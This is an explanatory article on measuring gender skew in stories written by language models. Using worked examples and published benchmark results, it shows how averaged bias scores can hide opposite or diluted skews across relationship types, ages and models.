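# Gender skew by relationship type in AI-generated fiction: what averages hide and how to break the scores down

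## What a gender bias score for generated stories measures

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, write a great deal of fiction on request, such as bedtime stories, romances and scenes for novels. Researchers often use stories to test these systems for gender bias because a story leaves many small details for the model to fill in. The request may not specify who leads, who apologises or who saves the day. A gender bias score summarises how the model filled in such details across hundreds or thousands of stories, usually as a single number, with zero meaning no difference between men and women.

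A gender bias score is an average across stories that can differ from one another. For example, a model might put women in charge in its romances and men in charge in its office stories. The practical question is when a single score can represent all of a model's stories.

### One story, from prompt to score

In one prompt from GENRES, the benchmark in *From Individuals to Interactions* (Xu and Wang, 2025), the user is presented as a novelist with two characters and provides their names, ages and relationship and a situation they are in. The user asks for a short profile of each character and a scene of about 500 words. The prompt also includes a picture, which does not matter here. One name comes from a list of common American girls' names and the other from a list of boys' names. Where the two roles differ, the prompt specifies only that one character is, for instance, the class monitor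 and the other the classmate, so the model chooses which character has which role.

Suppose the names are Emma and Noah, teammates at a hackathon (a programming contest) who disagree about their presentation minutes before it starts. An invented answer, far shorter than a real one, might run:

> Noah wanted to open with the live demo. Emma wanted to open with the patients. Noah slammed his laptop shut. Emma proposed trying both versions on the next table. Noah laughed and agreed. Emma thanked him and picked up the microphone.

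Software then turns the text into labels. A grammar parser counts how often each character is the subject of a sentence, which is three times each for Noah and Emma. A sentiment classifier marks every sentence as positive or negative. Suppose it marks one of Noah's three sentences (the laugh) and two of Emma's as positive. A judge model, which is a language model that labels stories, picks Emma as more likely to be the leader of the pair.

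Each label yields a signed gap, the male character's value minus the female character's. For grammatical subjects the gap is 3 − 3 = 0. For positive sentences it is 33% − 67%, or about −33 percentage points. For leadership it is 0 − 1 = −1. The same six sentences are therefore balanced when one counts subjects, tilted somewhat towards Emma when one counts positive sentences, and tilted as far as possible towards her when one counts leadership. A positive gap means that men get more of whatever is counted, and a negative gap means that women do. Having more is not always flattering, as with sentences about losing one's temper.

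None of this shows bias yet. Somebody had to pick up the microphone. A claim of bias needs many stories, with names and situations varied, in which the microphone keeps going to the same gender. Hence the average:

$$\text{aggregate score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(v_i^{m}-v_i^{f}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of stories, and $v_i^{m}$ and $v_i^{f}$ are the values for the man and the woman in story $i$. An aggregate score is the average of a signed gap, or some other bias measure, over all the stories in an evaluation.

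The score from this formula also depends on which stories are counted. Suppose a judge model labels 60 of 100 stories as having no leader, 25 as having a female leader and 15 as having a male leader. The gap over all 100 stories is −10 points. Xu and Wang average their status measure only over stories where the judge model marks a difference between the characters. Under that rule, the same labels give a gap of −25 points. Both figures are valid, but the larger gap applies only to stories that have a leader.

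A gender bias score can average the gaps between male and female stories with or without their direction. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, asked models for bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have one of 40 occupations, and labelled each story male or female by counting its pronouns. Their "skew" score averages the signed gap over the occupations. Their "neutrality" score averages the size of each gap and ignores its direction, so a higher score means the model is less neutral. If a model made every future carpenter a boy and every future nurse a girl, skew over those two jobs would be zero and neutrality would be at its maximum.

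### Three things that go by the name of gender skew

The most literal kind of skew is a difference in how often each gender appears or gets a given role. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six models finish a very short story about a talking animal whose gender the prompt left open. Across 23,800 stories, the models called the animal "he" in 40.6% and "she" in 2.2%. In the remaining 57.2%, they used "it" or repeated the animal's name. The signed gap is 40.6 − 2.2 = +38.4 percentage points.

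A bias score can also count gendered words instead of protagonists. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the female share of a story's gendered names and nouns from the male share. For simple children's stories with no character traits specified, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, averaged +0.432, or roughly 72% male words and 28% female. The two methods can give different results for the same story, as when a boy hero has a mother, two sisters and a grandmother, so the protagonist is male but most of the gendered words are female.

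Counting male and female characters doesn't measure skew in how a story describes them. Every story in Xu and Wang's benchmark has exactly one man and one woman, so the counts are always equal. Yet in GPT-4o's stories, 75.3% of the sentences about the man were positive, compared with 79.4% of those about the woman, a gap of −4.1 points (man minus woman).

The remaining kind of score compares stories written for different readers. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models for matched bedtime stories for a daughter and a son, keeping the storyteller and the family's country of origin the same. They then counted words of agency (roughly, striving and achieving) and communion (warmth and togetherness) in the 62,873 usable stories. Agency words appeared 34.88 times per thousand words in stories for sons and 32.14 times in stories for daughters. Communion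 words appeared 46.00 and 49.33 times. With the son's version as the male value, the gaps are +2.74 words per thousand for agency and −3.33 for communion.

These counts cover the whole text, and a story for a daughter may star a boy, so they don't directly measure how the stories portray male and female characters. It is also unclear how much of the difference a listener would notice. When three reviewers compared 50 matched pairs of stories, their impressions correlated fairly well with the communion counts (0.67) but only weakly with the agency counts (0.25, too uncertain to distinguish from zero). The agency figure is therefore best read as a measure of vocabulary.

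### Skewed compared with what?

Zero is the neutral point for all these gaps, and it means that men and women get equal amounts of whatever the metric counts. Most story audits use this reference point, called parity, probably because it needs no outside data and is easy to explain. Choosing a different reference point can change the conclusion about bias.

A score can also compare stories with population shares instead of parity. Suppose 80% of workers in an occupation are women, and a model makes 70% of its fictional workers in that occupation women. The gap in the stories, men minus women, is 30 − 70 = −40 points, so measured against parity they have too many women. The gap in the real workforce is −60 points, so measured against that, the stories skew 20 points toward men. Someone who wants fiction to widen a child's sense of what is possible will prefer parity here, but it may not suit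 a training exercise that needs realistic characters.

Human-written fiction is another possible yardstick, and the animal stories show how slippery it can be. Finkley and colleagues had survey data from 1,327 people who completed almost the same story, always with the animal going to a river. The fair comparison is therefore with the models' river stories alone:

| Who completed the story | Masculine | Feminine | Neither | Signed gap | Masculine share where the animal has a gender |
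|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 31.6% | 2.8% | 65.6% | +28.8 points | 92% |
| Survey respondents | 39.8% | 13.4% | 46.7% | +26.4 points | 75% |

Measured against parity, both the models and the people surveyed skew heavily masculine. The models' signed gap is only 2.4 points larger than the human baseline because the models avoided gender more often. When they did assign a gender, their choices were far more lopsided than people's. The "human-written" baseline consists of quick survey answers from followers of *The Pudding*, a data journalism site. Published novels or picture books might give a different baseline.

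The bedtime stories avoid the problem because the son's story is compared with the daughter's story from an otherwise identical prompt. If the researchers believe a child's gender alone shouldn't change what the story offers, then the right target is a difference of zero, whatever the population looks like.

### Categories, breakdowns and standard errors

A category is one slice of the evaluation data, such as all the stories about couples. A breakdown reports the same measure separately for each category, which the research literature calls disaggregated evaluation. Anyone with a breakdown can compute an aggregate score after deciding how much each category should weigh, but the breakdown can't be recovered from the aggregate. With four equally weighted categories, an aggregate of −4 could mean that all four score −4, or that two score +10 and two score −18.

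Breaking a score down makes it noisier. A model writes a different story each time, so another batch from the same prompts would give a somewhat different gap. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value that an unlimited number of stories would give.

Lum and colleagues used Meta's Llama 2 models to generate 30 bedtime stories for each of 40 occupations. If a model were equally likely to make each future auditor a boy or a girl, the gap over 30 stories would have a standard error of about 18 points by their formula, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of +18 or −18. For the average over all 40 occupations, or 1,200 stories, the standard error falls to about 3 points, assuming the stories are independent. That average is precise, but it doesn't show whether the model favors boys or girls in stories about auditors. The gap for auditors measures the skew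 one cares about, but with 30 stories it is nearly useless unless it is very large.

### Four kinds of relationship

To split stories by relationship, Xu and Wang used a list of relationship types from the anthropologist Alan Page Fiske. In *The Four Elementary Forms of Sociality*, Fiske (1992) argues that people everywhere build most of their social life from four relational models, which differ in what the people involved pay attention to.

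In communal sharing, members of a group treat each other as equivalent, and belonging is what counts. Close kinship and intense love are the usual cases. In fiction, an example could be a husband and wife who live off one bank account after one of them loses a job, and never track who spent what.

In equality matching, people take turns, return favours one for one and keep track of any imbalance, as in a car pool or a babysitting cooperative. Emma and Noah fit this type because they are equal teammates. So do two neighbours who alternate the school run, one of whom is currently two trips behind.

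Market pricing relationships are based on ratios, such as prices, wages and rents, that compare what people get with what they pay. For example, a career consultant's client might wonder whether a third session is worth the fee.

In authority ranking, people relate to each other according to rank. Superiors have privileges and some control over their subordinates, and often owe them protection in return. An example is an editor-in-chief who pulls a young journalist's article and then defends the journalist to the publisher.

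People combine the four models, so the boundaries between them blur. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relational Models Theory* gives the example of a customer and a waiter. The customer pays for a service, which is market pricing, but the service consists partly of taking orders, which is authority ranking. Classification also depends on culture, which is a particular problem for a study of gender. Fiske counts relations between men and women in many traditional societies as authority ranking, so the same marriage can look communal to one reader and hierarchical to another.

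Fiske's four models also affect which questions make sense. In his account, rank is undefined within communal sharing, so a judge model has no basis for deciding which partner in a purely communal loving couple has the higher status. The same question about an editor and a journalist has an obvious answer. A "status gap" averaged over both kinds of story therefore mixes two different measurements, whether or not the model that wrote the stories treats men and women differently in them.

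An overall score can get the direction of a skew right for every subgroup, even if it gets the size wrong for some. In bedtime stories pooled across models, Muthukumarana and colleagues found more agency words for sons and more communion words for daughters across all 35 countries of origin and all 12 storytellers. But a score from one kind of writing may not apply to another. Of the three Llama 2 models that Lum and colleagues tested, the middle-sized one had the smallest skew in bedtime stories, but not in short character sketches of product users or in exercises for learners of English, so choosing a model by its bedtime-story score would have meant choosing the wrong one for the other two tasks.

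Whether gender skew differs by relationship type has to be tested. If the gaps for couples, teammates, clients and subordinates are all similar, a single score is enough for most purposes. If they aren't, the aggregate describes only the mix of stories tested, and a user who asks only for romances may see a quite different skew.

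## How an average can hide a skew

Sorting stories into categories before averaging them doesn't change the aggregate score, but it shows where the score comes from. Suppose category $k$ contains $n_k$ of the $n$ stories and has an average signed gap of $d_k$. Then the aggregate $D$ is

$$D=\sum_k w_k d_k,\qquad w_k=\frac{n_k}{n}$$

Each weight $w_k$ is the category's share of the stories. The weights sum to 1, so the aggregate lies between the smallest and the largest category gap. Its position in that range depends on the mix of stories as well as the model that wrote them.

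### Cancellation

In an invented audit of 400 stories, each story has one man, one woman and one senior role. The man holds the senior role in 140 of the 200 workplace stories (70%) and 60 of the 200 family stories (30%), so men hold 200 of the 400 senior roles overall (50%). The signed gap, which is the men's share minus the women's, is 70 − 30 = +40 points for workplace stories and 30 − 70 = −40 points for family stories. Each type makes up half the stories, so the aggregate gap is 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × (−40) = 0.

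A model that chose the gender of every senior role by coin toss would also score about zero, but its users would get very different stories. Generating more stories wouldn't help distinguish the two models.

The zero also depends on the mix of stories the auditor requested. If the auditor had asked for 300 workplace stories and 100 family stories, the man would hold the senior role in 240 of the 400, and the same model would score +20.

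Xu and Wang publish their gaps by relationship type, so readers can check for cancellation in real stories. Opposing shifts also appear in other bias tests, including tests of compressed models. Quantization compresses a model by storing its weights with fewer bits, so that it can run on cheaper hardware. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, compared ten models with 50 quantized versions of them on 13 bias datasets. Even where the aggregate score didn't change significantly, up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased. Bias worsened by up to 18.6% for some social groups and improved by up to 14.1% for others. These are the extremes across many groups and models, so chance probably inflates them, and the responses most likely to switch were those that had high uncertainty before compression. Still, an unchanged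 aggregate score was poor evidence that compression hadn't affected a model's behaviour.

### Dilution

A large gap can also disappear from the average, even with no opposite gap to offset it, if the relationship type is rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 stories are about a boss and a subordinate, and that men lead by 20 points in those stories, with no gap in the rest. The aggregate is 0.05 × 20 = +1 point. If each story has exactly one leader, the standard error over 1,000 stories is about 3 points, so a 1-point gap would be indistinguishable from chance.

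Splitting the results only partly solves this, because the standard error for 50 stories is about 14 points. The auditor would need to generate more stories about bosses and subordinates.

*Keeping Up with the Language Models* (Baldini, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example. Its test set, BBNLI-next, has 12,860 items that each pair a factual passage with a sweeping claim about a gender, racial or religious group. The passage never settles whether the claim is true. When the researchers asked Meta's Llama 3 70B whether the passage made the claim true, only 3.4% of its answers were biased overall, compared with 13% on items about women as homemakers. Those items make up about 14% of the set, so they would account for roughly half of the model's biased answers.

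Smaller categories can differ more from the overall figure while affecting it even less. Another model, Merlinite, gave biased answers to 7.4% of all items but to 26% of those about men being rational. There are only 100 such items, so they add about 0.2 percentage points to the overall figure.

Such a figure can depend on how the question is worded, though. When the researchers asked whether the passage "entailed" the claim, instead of whether it made the claim true, the rationality items dropped out of Merlinite's four worst categories, which means their rate fell to 6.6% or less. Someone who saw only the "entailed" results might have missed a stereotype that they might have reported as a serious problem under the other wording.

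### Simpson's paradox

Cancellation and dilution can both mislead someone who is looking at a single model. Comparing two models adds another risk, because the models may have different weights. Here is an invented comparison:

| | Men lead in romances | Men lead in workplace stories | Romances as a share of stories | Men lead overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 70% | 20% | 62% |
| Model B | 35% | 75% | 80% | 43% |

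Model A's total is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 70 = 62%, and model B's is 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 75 = 43%. B makes men the lead more often than A in both romances and workplace stories. Its total is lower only because it wrote mostly romances, where both models favour women. A publisher who wanted fewer male leads and compared only the totals would mistakenly pick B.

This is Simpson's paradox, in which one side is ahead in every category but behind in the total. The best-known real case is graduate admission at Berkeley for autumn 1973, when the university admitted about 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell showed in 1975 that the women's disadvantage largely disappeared within departments. Their overall rate was lower because they had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

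With stories, the paradox can arise when a prompt leaves the genre open and the models choose different mixes of genres. The obvious remedy is to give both models the same prompts. If half the stories are romances and half are workplace stories, men lead in 50% of A's stories and 55% of B's. In this example, B is five points ahead under any shared mix, so the choice of weights doesn't affect the comparison, though it matters for other reasons.

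Using the same prompts gives every model the same weights, but gaps in opposite directions can still cancel. Model A now scores exactly 50%, a signed gap of zero, while its romances still have a gap of −40 and its workplace stories +40. Gaps in small categories are also still diluted. If boss-and-subordinate stories make up 5% of every model's prompts, a 20-point gap in them moves the aggregate by only one point.

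Even identical prompts may not produce identical weights, because some measures, like Xu and Wang's status measure, leave out some stories. Suppose models A and B each write 100 romances and 100 workplace stories. The judge model finds a leader in 25 of A's romances and all of its workplace stories. For B, it finds a leader in all of the romances and 25 of the workplace stories. Romances then make up 20% of A's 125 counted stories and 80% of B's. With the same rates as in the table, the totals are again 62% and 43%. To prevent this, an auditor has to calculate the gap in each category, then combine the gaps using weights fixed in advance.

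A related problem affects measures that pool sentences across stories. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the average of many ratios from the ratio of two sums. The paper is about training models, but the same arithmetic applies to audits. If a man has 8 positive sentences out of 10 in one story and 0 out of 2 in another, his average share is 40%, while his pooled share is 8 out of 12, or 67%. The weighted sum above applies to averages over stories. When an auditor pools sentences instead, the categories can have different weights for men and women, and even a single model can show a gap that exists in none of its categories.

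For instance, suppose 80% of sentences are positive in romances and 50% in workplace stories, for men and women alike. Men have 100 sentences in romances and 300 in workplace stories, and women have the reverse. Pooling gives men (80 + 150) / 400 = 57.5% positive sentences and women (240 + 50) / 400 = 72.5%. The pooled gap is −15 points, though the gap in each category is zero. (The model does treat men and women differently here, by giving men more sentences at work and women more in romances, but the difference isn't in tone.)

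### Opposite errors inside one score

Errors can also cancel within each category, because some scores, such as BBNLI-next's, subtract one kind of error from another. Baldini and colleagues designed BBNLI-next mainly for older, smaller language models that classify a claim as following from a passage, contradicting it or neither. The correct answer is always "neither". A model makes a pro-stereotype error if it accepts a stereotype, such as women being bad at programming, or rejects the same claim about men. It makes an anti-stereotype error if it rejects the stereotype or accepts the claim about men.

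The bias score that came with an earlier version of the benchmark, BBNLI, looks complicated, but it reduces to a subtraction. With $P$ pro-stereotype errors and $A$ anti-stereotype errors among $n$ items, it is

$$\left(\frac{2P}{P+A}-1\right)\times\frac{P+A}{n}=\frac{P-A}{n}$$

Baldini and colleagues tested four models on BBNLI-next (figures in percent of all items):

| Model | Pro-stereotype errors | Anti-stereotype errors | Aggregate score |
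|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 15.40 | 15.68 | −0.28 |
| RoBERTa | 16.78 | 15.95 | +0.83 |
| BART | 20.27 | 19.49 | +0.78 |
| ELECTRA | 36.70 | 29.58 | +7.12 |

Three of the four scores are close to zero, although those models got between 31% and 40% of the items wrong. On the easier original benchmark, RoBERTa's error rates were only 1.31% pro-stereotype and 1.27% anti-stereotype, for a score of +0.04. On BBNLI-next, both rates were more than twelve times as high, but the score rose by less than one point.

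Opposite skews in different categories also offset each other. BART scored −3.10 on gender, +4.47 on race and +2.84 on religion. Those topics make up 40.2%, 19.8% and 40.0% of the items, so the weighted sum is −1.25 + 0.89 + 1.14 = +0.78, the aggregate in the table. BART leaned against the stereotypes on gender and towards them on race and religion, but its aggregate score leans only slightly towards them.

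Some of those hidden errors are not bias, however. Some models reject the claim that white people live in clean and stable households and also reject the same claim about Black people. That counts as one error in each direction, but the model has treated both groups alike. When Baldini and colleagues separated out such pairs, they accounted for about half of ALBERT's errors and three quarters of ELECTRA's. ALBERT still had 7.45% pro-stereotype and 7.28% anti-stereotype errors, so its score hid real opposing biases. On religion, ELECTRA had 37.83% errors in each direction, all of them from such pairs. Its aggregate of zero was therefore correct about bias, although it hid the model's many errors.

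Counting differences regardless of direction avoids cancellation but lets in noise. *Instability Floors* (2026), on fairness audits of medical AI agents, notes that a signed test can miss effects that cancel across cases, while a count of changed decisions discards their direction. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) asked five models to assign urgency levels to 9,346 pairs of emergency-room cases that differed only in the patient's gender and first name. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the two versions different levels in 12.0% of pairs. After the researchers removed names, genders and ages, nothing distinguished the two versions, yet the model still gave them different levels in 11.9% of pairs, so the 12.0% rate is not evidence of a strong reaction to gender.

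The number of changes was therefore almost useless as a measure of gender bias, but their direction was much more informative. The woman got the less urgent level 2.15 times as often as the man when gender was visible, compared with a ratio of 1.00 when it was removed. In stories, too, when positive and negative gaps cancel out in an average, it is usually better to split the signed gaps by category than to drop the signs.

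### Better overall, worse when the facts are missing

Averages can also mislead people about whether an attempt to reduce bias has worked. BBQ, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions about social bias, asks each question in two contexts. In one item, a couple is choosing between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the question is who is a good preschool teacher. The ambiguous context gives no other information, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. The other context adds that the man has more experience and the woman has bad reviews, so the right answer is the man.

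BBQ's bias score for ambiguous questions multiplies how often a model names a person by how far those answers lean towards the stereotype, as *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) explains. A model that names someone in 10% of cases, and follows the stereotype in 90% of those, scores 0.10 × (2 × 0.90 − 1) = 0.08. One that names someone in 80% of cases, and follows the stereotype in 55% of those, also scores 0.08. A model that never names anyone scores zero, and so does one that always names someone but follows the stereotype half the time. That even split could equally come from opposite biases on different questions, although *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026), which adapts BBQ to the Philippines, interprets it as showing no bias.

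Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, used accuracy instead to study whether training a model against gender bias affects other biases. They trained three small open models, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on 3,847 BBQ questions about gender. They made two training pairs from each question, each with the right answer and one wrong answer, and used direct preference optimization to make the right answers more likely. Then they tested the models on 961 other gender questions and on all the BBQ questions about other attributes, such as age, religion and physical appearance.

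Overall, it looked like a clear success. Accuracy on the new gender questions rose from 73.68% to 94.34% for Mistral, from 78.46% to 93.65% for Llama and from 94.07% to 98.44% for Qwen. Accuracy on every other attribute also rose in all three models. But splitting the questions about physical appearance by context gives a different picture:

| Model | Ambiguous questions | Questions with enough information | Both together |
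|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.77% → 77.75% (−11.02) | 47.33% → 72.46% (+25.13) | 68.66% → 75.11% (+6.45) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.60% → 43.26% (−14.34) | 67.95% → 88.20% (+20.25) | 62.76% → 65.74% (+2.98) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.07% → 85.66% (−2.41) | 66.88% → 75.63% (+8.75) | 77.47% → 80.65% (+3.18) |

After training, all three models more often named a person without evidence. Llama also got worse on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation (−5.63 points) and disability (−3.98), although its overall accuracy on both attributes went up. Averaging over attributes would also have hidden these changes, since average accuracy on ambiguous questions rose by about 3 or 4 points in each model.

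In Paraschou and colleagues' results, accuracy fell on one kind of question and rose more on the other. The change in the total was between the two, as a weighted average must be when the weights stay the same. For Llama, the simple average of −14.34 and +20.25 is +2.96, almost exactly the reported +2.98. The paper links these findings to Simpson's paradox, but the total masks opposite changes rather than showing a true reversal, in which accuracy would fall on both kinds of question and rise in the total.

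The changing mix of questions has a small effect on Mistral's result. The simple average of its two changes is +7.06, while the reported change is +6.45. Accuracy counts only answers in the right format, and before training Mistral gave valid answers to 757 of the 788 ambiguous questions but only 714 of the 788 others. Its original total therefore gave slightly more weight to the questions it was better at. The difference of about 0.6 points is far too small to reverse the overall gain.

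In a true reversal, the total gets the direction wrong for every category, and giving both sides the same mix of categories corrects it. In a case of masking like this one, the total fairly summarizes a mixed result, but someone who cares about ambiguous questions has to look at them separately. The accuracy figures also don't show whether the new errors followed stereotypes or went against them. Because the study didn't include models trained on unrelated questions in the same format, it can't show how much of the damage came from learning about gender.

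### When the average loses little

If the gaps in all the categories have the same sign and a similar size, the average is the better number to report. In an invented example, a model has a true gap of −12 points in each of four categories, and an auditor generates 100 stories per category with one leader each. The standard error is about 10 points for each category and 5 points for the average. The average will typically be 2.4 standard errors from zero, which is decent evidence of a skew, while each category will be only 1.2 standard errors away. There is about a 39% chance that at least one category will show a gap in favour of men just by luck. An auditor who looked only at the breakdown might then try to explain a difference between categories that doesn't exist.

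Hiring decisions seem to be a real case of this kind. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, had five models score 60 Japanese-style résumés, each under male and female names. Résumés with women's names scored 0.162 points higher on a ten-point scale, a signed gap of −0.162. The researchers divided this average difference by its standard deviation to get an effect size of 0.219 in favour of women. Split by job, the effect was 0.171 for nurses, 0.207 for finance managers, 0.220 for doctors and 0.264 for secretaries. The models preferred women for all four jobs by similar amounts, including the senior jobs, where one might have expected them to prefer men.

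Averaging over models would lose more information than averaging over jobs. The effect ranged from 0.383 for GPT-4o to 0.072 for Llama 3.3 70B, and the Llama figure was too small to distinguish from zero. So a company could reasonably use one figure for all four jobs, but it should look up the figure for the model it plans to use.

An average can sometimes show the direction of a bias correctly but not its size. *BiasLab* (2026) measured bias on six workplace topics in twelve languages, and on every topic the bias in each language ran in the same direction as the overall result. Its size varied between languages, most of all on employment gaps and AI-assisted hiring, so a company that hires in only one language would need the figure for that language to know how large the bias is.

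## What a benchmark built on relationship types found

GENRES, the benchmark that supplied the prompt about Emma and Noah, lets researchers look for cancellation in real stories. Xu and Wang first posted it in June 2025 and have revised it since.

In a pilot study, models wrote either about one person or about a man and a woman together. The gender gap in warm language was larger when both appeared in the same story, so a test that covers one character at a time could miss some of the skew.

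### The prompts and the models

GENRES has 288 scenarios, 72 for each of Fiske's four relationship types. The communal scenarios cover three relationships (couples, close relatives and close friends) at three ages, with eight scenarios for each combination. The other types have 18 relationships each, six per age group, with four scenarios per relationship. Half the scenarios involve conflict and half cooperation. For example, a couple has to compromise over two careers, two neighbours with garden plots hurry to save their plants from frost, a seller raises the price of a figurine once a buyer shows interest, or a manager moves a senior employee out of mentoring. Each scenario comes with five pictures, which makes 1,440 prompts, or 360 per type.

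Xu and Wang tried to keep gender cues out of everything except the names. They chose pairs of roles without an obvious stereotype, such as an attending physician and a general physician instead of a doctor and a nurse. One man and one woman checked the AI-generated pictures and rejected any in which one figure dominated or the scene gave away the relationship. About a third passed.

The results don't cover non-binary characters. Xu and Wang warn against applying the results to other cultures, because the names are American and the situations mostly Western. The prompt also specifies which of the four relationship types the model should portray, which few ordinary users would do.

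The six models are GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal, DeepSeek's Janus-Pro-7B and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL (3 and 7 billion parameters). All date from 2024 or early 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about newer models.

### What the metrics count

GENRES has eight metrics. These five matter most for a breakdown:

| Metric | What it compares between the man and the woman |
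|---|---|
| Warmth ratio | Of the words in the character's profile that concern either warmth or competence, the share that concern warmth |
| Subject ratio | How many sentences have the character, by name, as subject |
| Status allocation | Who has the higher status, in stories where a judge model sees a difference |
| Positive sentences | Of the sentences with the character as subject, the share that are positive |
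| Main character | Which character, according to a judge model, contributes more or takes the first step towards settling the conflict or cooperating |

If a profile calls Emma kind, patient and ambitious, two of the three words concern warmth, so her warmth ratio is 67%. The subject ratio is a difference between two counts, despite its name.

The remaining metrics cover positive and negative words in the profiles, emotion words in the story, and whether a character has both strengths and flaws.

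Xu and Wang publish the main-character metric as a correlation between being male and being the main character. By their definition, every story that counts has one man, one woman and one main character. If men are the main character in a share $p$ of those stories, the correlation is

$$r=p-(1-p)=2p-1$$

The correlation is the signed gap written as a fraction, so −0.30 means that men are the main character in 35% of the stories and women in 65%.

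### Two models with the same average

These are the signed gaps in positive sentences, in percentage points. A negative gap means that more of the sentences about women were positive.

| Model | Communal | Equality | Market | Authority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | −5.36 | +2.76 | +1.36 | +1.20 | −0.01 |
| Janus | +0.50 | −0.86 | +0.14 | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| Qwen 3B | +0.47 | −2.95 | −0.38 | −2.23 | −1.27 |
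| Qwen 7B | −1.78 | −3.99 | −1.03 | −4.70 | −2.88 |
| GPT-4o | −4.78 | −6.50 | −1.59 | −3.48 | −4.09 |
| Gemini | −4.82 | −3.00 | −4.75 | −4.22 | −4.20 |

(The original table prints Phi-4's average gap as +0.01, but its averages for men and women, 53.66% and 53.67%, give −0.01.)

Phi-4 and Janus have the same average for different reasons. In Phi-4's communal stories, 56.9% of the sentences about women were positive, compared with 51.5% of those about men. In its other three types, men were ahead by between 1 and 3 points. Each type has a weight of one quarter, so the average gap, men minus women, is −1.34 + 0.69 + 0.34 + 0.30 = −0.01. Phi-4's gaps cancel out, while Janus's largest gap in any type is under one point. Someone choosing between the two models by their averages would see a tie, even if they only wanted stories about couples, families and friends.

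Phi-4's pattern is based on little data, though. On average, the model made each character the named subject of only about 1.6 to 4.1 sentences per story, depending on the relationship type. A character with two such sentences can only score 0%, 50% or 100%, so the score for a single story is very rough. The table has no error bars, so readers can't tell from it alone whether the pattern is more than chance.

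It would also be premature to call this a skew in romances, because couples account for only a third of the communal prompts and Xu and Wang don't report them separately. If the whole communal gap came from couples, the gap for couples would be about −16 points, and there would be none for relatives or friends. But the communal gap could equally come from stories about siblings.

Three of the other models, GPT-4o, Gemini and the larger Qwen model, wrote more positively about women in all four relationship types, so their averages at least have the right sign. Gemini's average of −4.20 is a decent guide to each type, since its gaps run from −3.00 to −4.82. GPT-4o has nearly the same average, but its gaps run from −1.59 to −6.50. Its average is about two and a half times the gap in its stories about clients and consultants.

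The models don't share a pattern across relationship types. The gap leans furthest towards women in communal stories for Phi-4 and Gemini, in equality stories for GPT-4o, Janus and the smaller Qwen, and in authority stories for the larger Qwen. GPT-4o's gap is largest in equality stories, and so is the average gap for GPT-4o, Gemini and the larger Qwen, although Xu and Wang describe these three models' gaps as largest in authority and communal stories.

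The average score across all six models is −2.6 points for communal stories, −2.4 for equality, −2.2 for authority and −1.0 for market. These averages make relationship type seem to matter little outside market stories, and they hide the change of sign between Phi-4's communal stories and its others. Scores therefore have to be broken down by model as well as by relationship type.

### Who acts in the story

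In GPT-4o's stories, the sign of the subject ratio depends on the relationship type. Women are the subject of slightly more sentences in stories about couples, friends and teammates, with a gap of −0.12 sentences per story in communal stories and −0.11 in equality stories. Men are the subject of slightly more where money or rank is involved, with a gap of +0.22 in market stories and +0.11 in authority stories. These gaps mostly cancel out, so the average is only +0.03.

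The gaps are tiny, though the skews appear to run in opposite directions. In market stories, GPT-4o made the man the subject an average of 5.19 times per story and the woman 4.97 times. That gives him one extra sentence in every four or five stories, which a reader would be unlikely to notice.

The measurement error may be just as large. Xu and Wang took finished stories, swapped the male and female names, pronouns and common gendered nouns, ran the software again, and matched the results back to the original characters. If the software treated both genders alike, the gap should have stayed the same. Instead, the average gap across the six models went from +0.13 sentences to about zero. That shift is larger than three of GPT-4o's four gaps.

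The positive-sentence gap was more robust to the same swap, shrinking from −1.83 to −1.58 points. This 0.25-point shift matters for Janus but is small next to Phi-4's gaps. The figures are averages over six models, so they could hide a larger shift in one of them.

Gemini gives stronger evidence that relationship type matters for who acts. It made men the subject more often in all four types, by 0.66 sentences in communal stories, 0.33 in equality, 1.41 in market and 1.48 in authority. Its average of +0.97 correctly shows a skew towards men, but not that the gap is about three times as large in market and authority stories as in communal and equality stories. Phi-4 leans towards women instead, and its gaps are also larger in market (−0.63) and authority stories (−0.40) than in communal (−0.19) and equality stories (−0.03).

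One possible reason is how the model assigns roles in market and authority stories. If Gemini usually makes the man the consultant, and consultants do more than clients, then men will be the subject more often even if the model writes male and female consultants the same way. The published gaps don't separate role assignment from how the model writes each character once the role is set.

### Age and status

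Xu and Wang also split their results by the characters' age, pooling the six models and three judge models. The table gives the gaps in percentage points, with the main-character correlations multiplied by 100:

| Metric | Young | Middle-aged | Old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status allocation | +5.2 | −13.1 | +0.7 |
| Warmth ratio | −1.1 | −5.8 | −8.3 |
| Main character | −25.2 | −31.8 | −34.1 |

Status is the clearest case of an average that fits no category. Among stories where the judge models found a difference in status, the man ranked higher in about 53% of those about young people, about 43% of those about middle-aged people, and almost half of those about old people. The simple average of the three gaps is −2.4 points, which suggests a slight lean towards women.

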